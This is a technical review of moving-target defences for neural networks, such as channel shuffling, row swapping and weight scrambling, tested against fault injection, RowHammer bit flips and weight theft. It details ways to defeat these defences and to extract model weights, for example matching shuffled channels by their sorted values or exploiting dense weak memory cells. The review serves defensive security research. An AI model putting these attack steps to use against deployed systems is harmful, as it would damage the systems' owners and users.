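A defender could save time by keeping each order for several inferences. Luo and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20 with a search size of 20. The attacker needed 193 rounds when the order changed at every inference, 93 when it changed at every second one, 73 when it changed at every fifth, and 16 without the defence. Shuffling half as often would save a little over 1% of the running time but roughly halve the number of rounds the attacker needs, so they recommend a new order for every inference.

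The size of the drop is hard to explain. The attacker scores each variant on 128 pictures, so even if the order changed only at every fifth picture, each score would average over about 26 orders, and she should learn little about any one of them. More likely, the order stayed the same for all 128 pictures used to compute a score. Keeping it for two or five scores would then let her compare several slots under the same order.

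Chance may also have played a part, since Luo and colleagues don't mention repeating this test. In *Deep-Dup*, three attacks on an undefended ResNet-20 with a 60% fault success rate took 88 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 66.5, so a difference of 20 rounds between single runs could easily be luck.

### Attackers who didn't appear in the tests

Luo and colleagues call a larger search the adaptive attacker's "only tool" against the randomness. This is true for an attacker who keeps using the same algorithm, but one who understood the defence might change it. She could score each slot on more images, measure whole layers before choosing slots, or put all her faults into the first layer, where protection was weakest in the single-layer test.

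They also describe their adaptive attacker as white-box, but they use the term differently from Rakin and colleagues. Their attacker knows how DeepShuffle works but not the network's structure or weights, and she still learns about the network only by trying faults and watching the outputs. Neither paper tests channel shuffling against someone who has a copy of the weights. Such an attacker could do most of her searching on her own computer, with no risk of discovery, and look for slots that do the most damage on average over thousands of random orders. The millions of profiling inferences, the main burden in defeating DeepShuffle, would no longer have to run on the victim's accelerator.

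The two networks that resisted the attack best were never tested against even the larger search. Running 1,000 rounds on ResNet-50 with a search size of 100 would take 25.6 million inferences, or more than a year on VTA. An attacker with a copy of the network could run them much faster on a few graphics processors, so it would be useful to know whether such a search would succeed.

DeepShuffle's list of pointers gives attackers a new target. If an attacker changed part of the list so that one layer used a different order from the next, the second layer would match its weights with the wrong inputs. In the three-unit example, this mistake alone turned an answer of 3 into 7. A single error in the list might do more harm than many duplication faults. The attacker would have to reach the memory of the processor that builds the list, perhaps through RowHammer. Luo and colleagues don't examine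 this attack.

They also don't say how the program generates its random numbers or turns them into an order. Either step could give the order away. The usual method, called the Fisher-Yates shuffle, works through a list of $N$ items from the end. At position $i$, it draws a random number $r$, computes

$$j = r \bmod (i+1)$$

and swaps items $i$ and $j$. The remainder normally requires a division, and a processor's power use during a division can reveal the numbers involved. An attacker who recovers every $j$ can retrace the swaps and reconstruct the whole order.

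*BlackJack* (2023) presents an attack on software that shuffles a neural network's calculations on small devices to keep its weights secret. It proposes a dedicated shuffling circuit that adds 0.56% to the running time, compared with over 100% for shuffling in software. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) explain how the division reveals the order and propose a fix that needs no new hardware. They multiply $r$ by a secret number before taking the remainder, then undo the multiplication using only addition and subtraction. On a small ARM processor, this took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one of 1,000.

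These attackers measured a microcontroller's power use directly and could analyse the recordings later. Someone attacking DeepShuffle would have to read the order through a sensor on the FPGA and use it before the inference ended. This may be too difficult, but VTA takes half a second to run ResNet-18, and if the program chooses all the orders at the start, most of that time remains for attacking the later layers. Puškáč and colleagues' fix would be a low-overhead precaution.

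Two later studies show how attackers can adapt, and two of DeepShuffle's authors worked on one of them. In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) attacked Secure Ibex, a processor that inserts dummy instructions at random to hide what it is computing. They recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it multiplied five inputs by five secret weights. Recovering each weight took between 150 and 670 recordings on the ordinary version of the processor, and between 10,000 and 37,000 with the dummy instructions.

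The dummy instructions changed the length of each recording, so Narkthong and colleagues kept recordings of similar length, in which the real instructions were more likely to line up. A fault attacker could likewise select trials with similar channel orders if she could identify them from an outward sign, such as a pattern in the power supply. Narkthong and colleagues concluded that dummy instructions alone might not be enough, and designed a processor that also shuffles its real instructions.

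The other study, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), considers a server that keeps changing a language model's weights without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. An attacker can defeat this by putting each piece into a standard order, but that requires seeing the weights, which a black-box fault attacker can't do.

### The reviewers' concerns

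The conference's reviewers accepted DeepShuffle but, in a summary published with the paper, questioned whether the defence would work for networks other than image classifiers, for large networks, and against attacks other than *Deep-Dup*. They also questioned how much it achieves, since in some of the results it weakens as the attacker tries harder.

In response to the first concern, Luo and colleagues cited the speech test, and ResNet-50 as an example of a large network. The speech test shows that the method runs on another kind of data, though the attack still succeeded. ResNet-50 is large for an image classifier, but it has only 23 million weights, while the language models they left to future work have billions.

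Their answer about other attacks was more speculative. They wrote that most attacks on weights need at least partial knowledge of the network, and that they expected the same moving-target approach to help against similar attacks, but they didn't test any. The claim that most attacks need this knowledge may also be going out of date, since *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) is about attackers who lack it.

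Luo and colleagues accepted the second concern, replying that a moving-target defence is only meant to make success less likely and that DeepShuffle makes attacks take 3 to 10 times as much effort. They added that it succeeds "in only a few cases where the post-attack accuracy is around 40%". None of the five networks in the main test ended near 40%; the closest was ResNet-18, at 35% after 400 rounds. The reply is more modest than the abstract, which claims an improvement "by orders", and it is closer to the results.

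They also argued that longer attacks are easier to detect. This is in tension with *Deep-Dup*, in which the same four researchers called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect the attack from the power supply, because the attacker's disturbances were mostly smaller than those of an ordinary network running on the chip. An operator would be more likely to notice the search from the million or more requests it needs, or from the wrong answers other users receive in the meantime. Neither paper tests a detector of this kind.

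No independent group appears to have published a replication of DeepShuffle, or an attack on it, by early December 2026.

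## Does moving weights around in memory stop bit-flip attacks?

DeepShuffle leaves the stored weights at the same addresses, so it does not protect against bit-flip attacks. A defender can instead keep moving the weights, or the memory rows around them. The attacker then has to retarget her attack after every move, and the defence works only if the next move comes before she finishes.

### How RowHammer flips a bit

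Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes each row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading any cell requires activating its whole row, and every activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips, even if the program doesn't have permission to access that neighbouring row.

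The number of activations needed to flip a bit, called the RowHammer threshold, has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (Woo, Saileshwar and Nair, 2022) lists published values that drop from 139,000 for early DDR3 memory to 4,800 for a newer type used in mobile devices. An activation takes about 45 nanoseconds, so 4,800 of them take about 0.2 milliseconds. Real attacks are slower because modern memory tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also activating decoy rows, which fill up the limited list of rows the memory can track.

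Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and under given conditions a weak cell usually flips in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. To change a particular bit of a weight, an attacker therefore has to get that bit stored in a weak cell that flips in the right direction.

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, showed how to flip chosen weight bits on an ordinary computer. Their white-box attacker runs a program on the victim's machine. She first hammers her own memory and records where the weak cells are. Then she ranks the weights' bits by gradient on her own copy of the network and looks for a small set of harmful bits that match the weak cells. Finally, she frees the memory pages containing those cells just before the victim loads its weights. The operating system tends to reuse the most recently freed pages first, so the weights land on the weak cells, and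 she hammers the rows on either side.

An attacker needs many weak cells to find one that can flip a chosen bit. The operating system moves data in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, and a bit keeps its position within its page. If weak cells are spread evenly and half flip in each direction, only one in 65,536 has the right position and direction for a given bit. Yao and colleagues' attacker therefore considers many harmful bits, since many different combinations can ruin the same network.

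In tests on 12 network designs, 2 to 24 targeted bit flips were enough to reduce each network to guessing, while 100 random flips reduced an 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy by less than 1%. Precision mattered because flips in the wrong places could undo some of the damage from the targeted ones.

A defence that moves the weights tries to satisfy the condition

$$t_{move} < t_{find} + t_{place} + t_{hammer}$$

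where $t_{move}$ is the time between moves, $t_{find}$ is the time the attacker needs to locate her target after a move, $t_{place}$ is the time she needs to bring it onto a weak cell, and $t_{hammer}$ is the time she needs to flip the bit. Placing the target is usually the slowest step. If the condition holds, she can still flip bits, but can't choose which weights they belong to.

### One shuffle a second

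*HammerDodger*, by Gongye and colleagues, reorders the network's channels in memory about once a second. It assumes an attacker who knows all the weights and finds her target immediately after each shuffle, so $t_{find}$ is zero. Based on *DeepHammer*, it estimates that she still needs dozens of seconds to place and flip a target, so the next shuffle should come well before she finishes.

The program also shuffles the weights when it first loads them, in case the attacker has already prepared weak cells for the original order. Its overheads on three 8-bit networks are listed below. The throughput figures include shuffling and monitoring but not reloads, and each check uses a single stored image.

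| Network | Shuffle | One check | Reload | Images per second, undefended | With HammerDodger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.44 ms | 0.42 ms | 25.71 ms | 2,370 | 2,351 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4.71 ms | 0.61 ms | 37.3 ms | 1,641 | 1,628 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14.36 ms | 1.63 ms | 209.71 ms | 86.3 | 85.1 |

The slowdown is about 0.8% for the two small networks and 1.4% for ResNet-18.

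Gongye and colleagues tested the protection by generating 20 sets of bit flips that ruined each undefended network and trying them against 4,000 random channel orders. Average accuracy stayed high, but the best and worst cases differed widely because in some orders the flips happened to hit critical bits.

Such accidents become likely if the attacker keeps going. Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. If each random flip has a chance $p$ of doing visible harm, the chance that at least one of $k$ flips does so is

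$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, this reaches 50% after 69 flips. The damage also accumulates because each shuffle copies the damaged weights to their new addresses.

Shuffling can even help an attacker who isn't targeting particular weights. If the weights never move, a weak cell flips once and then has no further effect. If they move around within the same physical memory, each shuffle puts a different weight on that cell, and the attacker can flip a bit in that weight too. Gongye and colleagues don't say whether their shuffled copies go to fresh memory or reuse the old pages. If they reuse the old pages, a single weak cell could damage about 30 weights a minute, since the bit stored there will be in the right state to flip about half the time. At that rate, the attacker would reach 69 flips in a little over two minutes without having to place anything in memory again.

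HammerDodger therefore includes a monitor that looks for damage and reloads the network from disk. It stores 20 images with the scores that the undamaged network gave them. After each batch of 128 ordinary images, it runs one of the stored images and computes

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert L'_i - L_i \rVert_1}{N}$$

where $L_i$ contains the original scores for image $i$ and $L'_i$ the current ones. The double bars mean adding up the sizes of all the differences, and $N$ is presumably the number of scores. If the average of the 20 most recent distances exceeds a threshold, the program reloads the weights. Comparing scores is much cheaper than measuring accuracy on thousands of test images.

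With the threshold set below 6, all three networks lost little or no accuracy, but reloads were more frequent. ResNet-18 lost less than 10% of its throughput, while the smaller networks lost more because a reload takes longer relative to their inference time. Reloading after every batch would slow ResNet-20 by about a third, based on the figures in the table.

The monitor takes time to react because it resets all the distances to zero after a reload and then updates only one per batch. If the damage produces a distance five times the threshold on every stored image, the average crosses the threshold on the fifth batch. That takes about a quarter of a second for ResNet-20 but more than seven seconds for ResNet-18, and users receive faulty answers until then.

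A check that uses stored images could also miss damage that hardly affects those images. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) made an 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen picture with an average of 7.37 flips, while accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.09%. Their method changes weights that feed just two of the 1,000 class scores, so averaging over all the scores would dilute the change. But an attacker would have to aim all those flips precisely, and shuffling should prevent that as long as it moves the weights before she finishes.

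The copy on disk may not be entirely safe either. Operating systems normally keep recently read files cached in memory, in their original order, and Yao and colleagues' attacker must be able to map the victim's weight file into her own program. If she corrupted the cached copy, HammerDodger might reload damaged weights. Gongye and colleagues don't discuss this risk, which a defender could avoid by bypassing the cache.

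Some critical data lie outside the weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei flipped bits one at a time in a small digit classifier compiled for AMD's DPU accelerator. About a fifth of the flips caused a crash, a lock-up or a substantial loss of accuracy. The scale factors used in quantisation were especially vulnerable, and a single flip in one could reduce a network's accuracy to chance level. Random flips would hit scale factors less often in a large network, where weights make up nearly all the data. But if a layer has only one scale factor, channel shuffling can't swap it with another.

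Gongye and colleagues ran their accuracy tests in ordinary neural network software and don't report hammering real memory while HammerDodger was running. Their results show how well networks with shuffled weights tolerate bit flips. The claim that a one-second shuffle is too fast for an attacker is based on the preparation time in *DeepHammer*.

### Moving rows inside the memory

HammerDodger works in software and needs to know the network's structure. Hardware designers have proposed moving whole memory rows instead, which protects any kind of data. One such design, Randomized Row-Swap, moves the row that the attacker is hammering. When a row reaches a set number of activations, the memory controller swaps its contents with those of a random row. The attacker's program keeps using the same address, but that address now leads to a different physical row with different neighbours.

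For a threshold of 4,800 activations, the controller swaps rows after every 800. The attacker would have to land on the same physical row six times within one refresh interval, which would take about three years of blind guessing.

Woo and colleagues found a way to break this defence in less than a day. Their attack, called Juggernaut, takes advantage of the activations that the swaps themselves cause. Exchanging two rows means writing new data into the original location, which activates it once more. If the attacker continues, the controller first returns the row to its original place and then moves it elsewhere, adding up to two further activations there each time. After one swap and 800 of these rounds, the original location has received

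$$800 + (2 \times 800 + 1) = 2{,}401$$

activations, only 800 of them from the attacker's own accesses before the first swap. She now needs three lucky guesses instead of six.

Woo and colleagues' replacement, Secure Row-Swap, moves a row to its next random location without first returning it to its original one, and counts how often each row moves. An extended version, Scalable and Secure Row-Swap, holds suspicious rows in the processor's cache until the next refresh, so that further accesses don't reach the memory. In simulations with a threshold of 1,200, this version slowed programs by 0.7% on average, and Woo and colleagues estimate that it would withstand attacks for years.

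Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *DNN-Defender* (2023) that moving the hammered row isn't enough to stop an attacker who knows the memory layout, because she can track the row that holds the critical weight and hammer whichever row is next to it. They say that even Secure Row-Swap would fail against her within a day. The two groups disagree mainly about what the attacker can find out, since row swapping assumes that the new locations stay secret.

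DNN-Defender moves the rows that hold critical weights. Before deployment, the defender runs the attacker's own search on a copy of the network and records the bits it finds. He then repeats the search without those bits, and continues until he has a list as long as he wants to protect. While the network runs, the memory carries out the following steps for each row on the list:

1. It copies a random row into a reserved row.
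2. It copies the critical row into the random row's place.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row into the critical row's old place.
4. It copies another row that the hammering may have weakened into the reserved row.

Each copy activates the row it reads, which restores that row's charge, so even an attacker who knows exactly where the critical row has gone has to start hammering again from zero. DNN-Defender therefore doesn't depend on secrecy. It works even if $t_{find}$ and $t_{place}$ are both zero, as long as the memory moves the row before the attacker reaches the threshold.

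This deadline is much shorter than HammerDodger's. At 45 nanoseconds per activation, an attacker reaches a threshold of 4,800 activations in 216 microseconds. One swap takes 270 nanoseconds, so a memory bank could protect at most 800 rows in that time, and doing so would leave no time for ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues put the limit for the whole memory at about 28,000 critical rows with a threshold of 4,000, and 7,000 with a threshold of 1,000. The defence can therefore protect fewer rows in more vulnerable memory, which has a lower threshold.

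This is more than enough for the image classifiers in their tests. At 8 kilobytes a row, the 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18 fill only about 1,400 rows. A language model with eight billion one-byte weights would fill almost a million rows, and the defender could protect roughly 3% of them at a threshold of 4,000.

Zhou and colleagues considered two attackers who both know the weights. The "semi-white-box" attacker doesn't know about the defence, so she attacks the most harmful bits, which are all protected, and achieves nothing. The fully white-box attacker knows which bits are protected and looks for others. On VGG-11, she needed about six times as many additional flips when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, her attack did about as little damage as flipping random bits.

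They also compared several defences on ResNet-20, which started at 91.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. SHADOW is another design that shuffles rows inside the memory.

| Defence | Bit flips | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.90% |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 342 | 75.65% |
| Secure Row-Swap | 378 | 75.92% |
| SHADOW | 985 | 88.80% |
| DNN-Defender | 1,150 | 91.71% |

DNN-Defender's perfect score is unsurprising, because in this test it protected exactly the 1,150 bits that the attacker tried to flip. If the swaps always happen in time, the result shows that the defender chose the right bits.

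All of this evidence comes from simulations of circuits and memory systems. The design adds 0.02% to the chip's area and reserves no extra memory. But it needs a memory controller that can issue the swaps and DRAM that can copy rows internally, so an accelerator's owner couldn't install it as an update. Zhou and colleagues don't explain where the controller records the new address of each row. One of them, Rakin, also worked on *DeepHammer*, *Deep-Dup* and DeepShuffle, so tests by an unconnected group would be valuable here too.

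### Graphics processors and the shrinking preparation time

Until 2025, RowHammer research dealt mostly with the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card that some cloud providers also rent out. They could flip only eight cells in the four memory banks they tested, and none on two other cards, including the A100 used in data centres.

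Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. The exponent of such a number sets its scale, and changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A single flip of this bit, in either of two weak memory cells that lined up with it, cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. Flips in two other cells, which lined up with less important bits, had almost no effect.

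The experiment also happens to test shuffling. Lin and colleagues couldn't choose which weight to hit, so they moved the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, which put a different weight on the weak cell. The most damaging of the first eight attempts removed, on average, more than 99% of the original accuracy. A defender who shuffled these networks would be doing much the same thing for the attacker. Channel shuffling changes which weight is on the cell, but the cell still lines up with the top bit of the exponent.

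Moving the weights therefore makes sense only for networks that tolerate random flips, such as 8-bit ones. Gongye and colleagues similarly call floating-point networks unsuitable for security-sensitive uses. Many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, whose top exponent bit is in the same position. The same two cells would flip that bit too, multiplying a typical weight by $2^{128}$. Lin and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how this would affect a language model's answers.

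Two proposed defences move data. The graphics driver could place data at different physical addresses each time a program runs, which would force the attacker to map the memory again. The memory allocator could also wait before reusing freed blocks. Changing the addresses would have been a serious obstacle in 2025, when preparing an attack on an A6000 GPU took most of a day.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cut this to under a minute. Earlier attacks on graphics cards activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and spreads the accesses so that the card can't merge them. On the A6000, it produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The times below are for an attack on page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use.

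| Card | Preparation with GPUHammer | Preparation with GPUThor | Final stage with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 1,313.6 min | 0.8 min | 0.3 min |
| A5000 | 6.7 min | 0.4 min | 0.2 min |
| A4500 | 246.3 min | 1.0 min | 0.2 min |
| A4000 | 413.8 min | 1.0 min | 0.2 min |

The final stage, which includes placing the data and hammering it, takes 12 to 18 seconds. If an attack on weights took as long, a one-second shuffle would still be fast enough.

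That margin depends on weak cells being rare, however. At the density Lin and colleagues found on the A6000, the 11.7 million weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 would cover about 1,300 weak cells. After each shuffle, an attacker who could see the new order might find that one of these cells already held a harmful bit, which would reduce $t_{place}$ to zero. She could use only cells whose neighbouring rows she controlled, but even a tenth of them would give her about 130 to choose from. She would then need time only for the hammering, and each attempt at a row in GPUHammer lasted 128 milliseconds, so shuffling once a second would be too slow.

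The same problem may affect the DDR4 memory that many FPGA accelerators use. Lin and colleagues cite up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte from Blacksmith, an earlier attack on DDR4. Gongye and colleagues knew of Blacksmith but assumed about a dozen flips, because they considered more than one flip in a 4-kilobyte page hard to produce reliably and expected hundreds to take days to prepare. Where weak cells are dense, it is safer to assume that the defender has only the time the hammering takes in which to move the weights, as DNN-Defender tries to do.

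Shuffling faster is difficult for large networks. At the speed HammerDodger achieved on ResNet-18, reordering eight billion weights would take nearly ten seconds. Graphics memory can copy data much faster than the workstation in that test, so a program written for it might be faster, but HammerDodger was tested only on networks of up to 11.7 million weights.

Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in each small block of data. Amir (2026) reported in September, in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, that the company had recommended this for a year. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, each of which shut the card down. They also caused one triple flip that the card failed to detect. But error correction did slow the attack, because finding usable combinations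 of weak cells without triggering a shutdown took about four days. If the driver also changed the memory layout more often than every four days, preparing an attack could become difficult again.

Lin and colleagues found that the attack caused no bit flips in the newer graphics cards they tested, or in cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most data-centre accelerators. Some cards can also give each customer separate memory channels, which keeps the attacker's rows away from the victim's. Sims noted in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported RowHammer in a real attack.

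Where the attack works, a page table may be a more attractive target than the weights. An attacker who corrupts one can gain read and write access to all the memory on the card, and Lin and colleagues went on to take control of the whole computer. The attacker could then find the weights after every shuffle and overwrite as many as she liked, or switch the shuffling off.

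## Does shuffling stop an attacker from copying the weights?

An attacker who can read all the memory on a graphics card, or record every weight on its way to an accelerator, could copy the network instead of damaging it. Channel shuffling doesn't prevent this, because a consistently shuffled network gives the same answers as the original.

In the three-unit example, the accelerator might receive the units in the order c, a, b, and the next layer's weights in the same order. An attacker who records both layers has a network that gives the same output as the original for every input, including 3 for the input (1, 2). She doesn't need to know that the owner's stored copy begins with a. If the defender picks a new order for the next inference, she can record a second working copy.

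This argument follows from the mathematics of channel shuffling, but nobody seems to have tested it by trying to copy a network that DeepShuffle was protecting. An attacker would also need the biases, the scale factors and the network's structure. On VTA, the accelerator's traffic would not include the weights of the first convolution and the last fully connected layer, because those layers run on the processor beside it. In ResNet-18, these two layers contain about 520,000 of the 11.7 million weights. The attacker would have to find those weights elsewhere in the machine or train replacements.

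Complete recordings are practical on at least some hardware. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a company that sells devices containing its private neural network. The buyer can attach an analyser to the PCIe link between the main processor and the graphics processor. The link was unencrypted, so the buyer could read its traffic however well the company had protected the two processors.

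Zhu and colleagues first ran networks they already knew. They noted which commands the graphics processor received for each type of layer, and where those commands contained the layer's settings and the address of its weights. Then they captured packets while the victim network classified a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. They sorted the packets by identification number and tag, picked out the relevant commands and rebuilt the network.

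They tested a classifier of handwritten digits, ResNet-20, and VGG-16, which has 15 million weights, on each of three Nvidia cards. All nine copies matched the originals' accuracy exactly on 10,000 test images, and each took between 5 and 17 minutes to rebuild. Some copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, but these have an effect only during training.

### Recordings with gaps

The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, slightly too little for a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues suggested recording the first layers during one inference and later layers during another, then joining the two recordings.

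Shuffling would complicate this, because the pieces would come from inferences with different orders. If the attacker took one layer of the three-unit network from each of two inferences, she might get the mismatched network that gave 7 instead of 3. In a simple chain of layers, she could avoid this by making the recordings overlap. Suppose one covers layers 1 to 5 and the other layers 5 to 10. If layer 5 has 64 input channels and three-by-three grids, each of its output channels has 576 weights. Shuffling the inputs rearranges these weights but doesn't change their values, so she can sort each output channel's values and look for the same sorted list in the other recording. Two different channels are very unlikely to have identical lists. Once she has matched the channels, she can put the second recording into the order of the first.

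An attacker who captures only a small, isolated piece of each inference has a harder task. If the order were fixed, she could tell where a piece belongs from when it arrives. Shuffling removes that information, so she could recognise a piece she had seen before but might not know which channels it connects. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes putting each piece into a standard order, but this works only if the pieces are large enough to have a standard order.

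DeepShuffle keeps its order secret only from attackers who can't see the addresses of the stored weights. Those addresses stay the same, so a probe that captures them along with the data would show which stored weights each piece of data came from. The attacker could then collect the pieces over many inferences and put them together by address.

### Hiding the order of packages or layers

Package shuffling is different because the packages don't form a working network in the order they are sent. If each package has a readable header giving its position, an eavesdropper can sort the packages as easily as the accelerator can. If the sender and receiver instead generate the order from a shared secret, the eavesdropper gets all the values but doesn't know where they belong.

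An attacker could match packages between two recordings by their values, but if the orders are random and independent, this wouldn't reveal the packages' proper places. Matching becomes useful once she has another source of information. A single recording from before the defender switched shuffling on would give her the whole order. If some other leak occasionally revealed one package's place, she could recognise that package in every later recording and gradually fill in the rest. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the order she could recover from such clues.

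US patent 11556859, *Method for AI model transferring with layer and memory randomization* (2023), covers a coarser version of the idea, in which a computer sends whole layers to an accelerator in random order. The claimed method also gives some layers random addresses in the accelerator's memory. The computer shuffles the list of layers using a seed number, then updates the pointers that each calculation uses to find its weights, so the accelerator can run the layers in their normal order. This suits a graphics processor that stores the whole network in its own memory, but wouldn't suit an accelerator that fetches one layer at a time.

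According to the patent's description, random order "may substantially increase the difficulty for an attacker to obtain and rebuild the model". The description gives reasons for this claim but no measurements, and there appears to be no published test of it.

There are reasons to doubt it. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, which could arrive in 21! orders, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$. But layers of different shapes mostly have different sizes, and an attacker who knows the design can identify many of them by size alone. The only ones she could confuse are four layers with 64 input and 64 output channels, and three each with 128, 256 and 512. That leaves

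$$4! \times 3! \times 3! \times 3! = 5{,}184$$

orders, few enough to try them all on some labelled pictures.

An attacker might be able to find the weights despite the shuffling. In the Hermes attack, the commands that started each calculation contained the address of its weights. If the accelerator in the patent receives its updated pointers over the same unencrypted link, the attacker can follow them to the right layers, however random the addresses are. Zhu and colleagues said that disguising commands and weights in general would make their Hermes attack harder but couldn't prevent it completely.

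*AI-MTD* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) proposes a moving-target defence for a network that its owner distributes as a file, before it reaches any accelerator. The owner rearranges the weights inside a protected part of the computer and separately stores the mapping that restores them. A customer downloads the scrambled file but must prove he is authorised before a cloud service gives him the mapping. Gilkarov and Dubin say that, as far as they know, this is the first solution of its kind for AI weights. HammerDodger and DeepShuffle are older, but they protect a network while it is running.

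Scrambling the weights of a 2,500-megabyte network took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encrypting it. The scrambled file also keeps its usual format, so a website that hosts models can still read its description. The difference in speed is so large partly because Gilkarov and Dubin used Fernet, a slow encryption method. Modern processors have special instructions for AES encryption, and at a published figure of eight clock cycles for 16 bytes, their 3.1 GHz server could encrypt the same file in about 0.4 seconds. Saving a protected file of that size took about four seconds longer than saving an ordinary one, so the 0.1 seconds is only a small part of the added time.

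Gilkarov and Dubin also altered 129 networks and detected the change every time. This shows the value of checking a file against a stored fingerprint, which would work just as well on unscrambled weights. They didn't test whether a thief could work out the original arrangement. The thief would have unlimited time to try, because the stolen file stays in one order. The protection also ends once the customer restores the network, because the weights then travel to the accelerator in their original order.

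### Stealing a few bits at a time

Some attackers can't record the weights but can infer parts of them. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) uses RowHammer to read memory instead of changing it. A weak memory cell flips most readily when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. The attacker arranges for the victim's weights to lie on either side of a row of her own, hammers, and checks whether her bit has flipped. If it has, she knows the value of the neighbouring bits. She doesn't alter the victim's data, so the network keeps working and its owner has little reason to suspect an attack.

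The experiment used an ordinary desktop processor with DDR3 memory. After about 4,000 rounds of hammering, the attacker had recovered the most significant bit of more than 90% of ResNet-18's weights, and all eight bits of 55% to 63% of them. Each round took about four minutes when the attacker focused on the most significant bits.

The attacker then trained a substitute network. She was assumed to know the original's structure and have about 8% of its training data, but not to see its outputs. Each leaked bit narrows the range of values a weight can have. For example, if the first two bits of an 8-bit weight are 0 and 1, the weight must be between 64 and 127. Training starts such a weight near the middle of its range and penalises changes that move it away from there. Fully recovered weights stay fixed, and the rest must be learned from the data.

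The figures below are the substitutes' accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those for 1,500 rounds are from an attacker who concentrated on the most significant bits.

| Network | Original | Structure only | 1,500 rounds, 3.9 days | 4,000 rounds, top bits, 10.4 days | 4,000 rounds, all bits, 17.3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 72.68% | 77.0% | 88.65% | 89.15% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.11% | 72.59% | 76.97% | 89.42% | 88.02% |
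| VGG-11 | 89.96% | 70.9% | 72.81% | 79.84% | 84.67% |

An attacker who stopped early did little better than one who knew only the network's structure. After 4,000 rounds, the ResNet substitutes were within about five percentage points of the originals' accuracy and were good enough to prepare further attacks. When Rakin and colleagues slightly altered images to fool the ResNet-18 substitute, the original network classified only about 2% of them correctly. It classified 63% correctly when the images were prepared with a substitute based on the structure alone.

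HammerDodger might do a great deal against this attack, though DeepShuffle would do nothing. The attacker collects leaked bits over more than a week and has to know which weight each one belongs to. If the weights changed places every second, they would move more than 200 times during a single round. She couldn't match the bits by value either, since each is only a 0 or a 1. Moving the weights seems more promising against this theft than against any other, but nobody appears to have tested it.

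### Averaging many noisy readings

Shuffling also helps against attackers who work out the weights from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The usual method is correlation power analysis. The attacker gives the network known inputs and measures the power while the chip multiplies one of them by a secret weight. For each possible weight, she calculates how many ones the product would contain in binary, because chips tend to use more power when they handle more ones. The correct weight is the one whose predictions best match the measurements.

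A single recording is usually too noisy to reveal the weights, so the attacker combines many. In the experiments for *BlackJack*, 100 recordings were enough to recover all the weights of a small network on an ARM microcontroller. A larger network wouldn't need more, because she can analyse the same recordings separately for each weight. But the multiplication she is studying has to happen at the same moment in every recording.

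Suppose that the chip performs $N$ multiplications in random order. At any one moment, the attacker sees her target in only one recording out of $N$, and the correlation $\rho$ between predictions and measurements drops to roughly $\rho/N$. The number of recordings she needs is proportional to $1/\rho^2$, so it grows from $R$ to about

$$R_{shuffled} \approx N^2 R$$

The attacker can do better by adding up the measurements from all $N$ moments. The sum always includes her target, along with noise from the other multiplications, so the correlation drops only to about $\rho/\sqrt{N}$ and she needs about $N R$ recordings. Both rules make the simplifying assumption that the other multiplications behave like random noise of similar strength.

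*BlackJack* claims that an attacker would need on the order of $N!$ recordings, which for a neuron with 64 weights would take $4 \times 10^{78}$ years at 1,000 recordings a second. Like the factorials quoted for DeepShuffle, this figure counts every possible order of all the weights, but the attacker only needs one weight to turn up at a given moment often enough. By the square rule, an attack that needs 100 recordings without shuffling needs about 410,000 with it ($100 \times 64^2$), which she could collect in seven minutes at the same rate.

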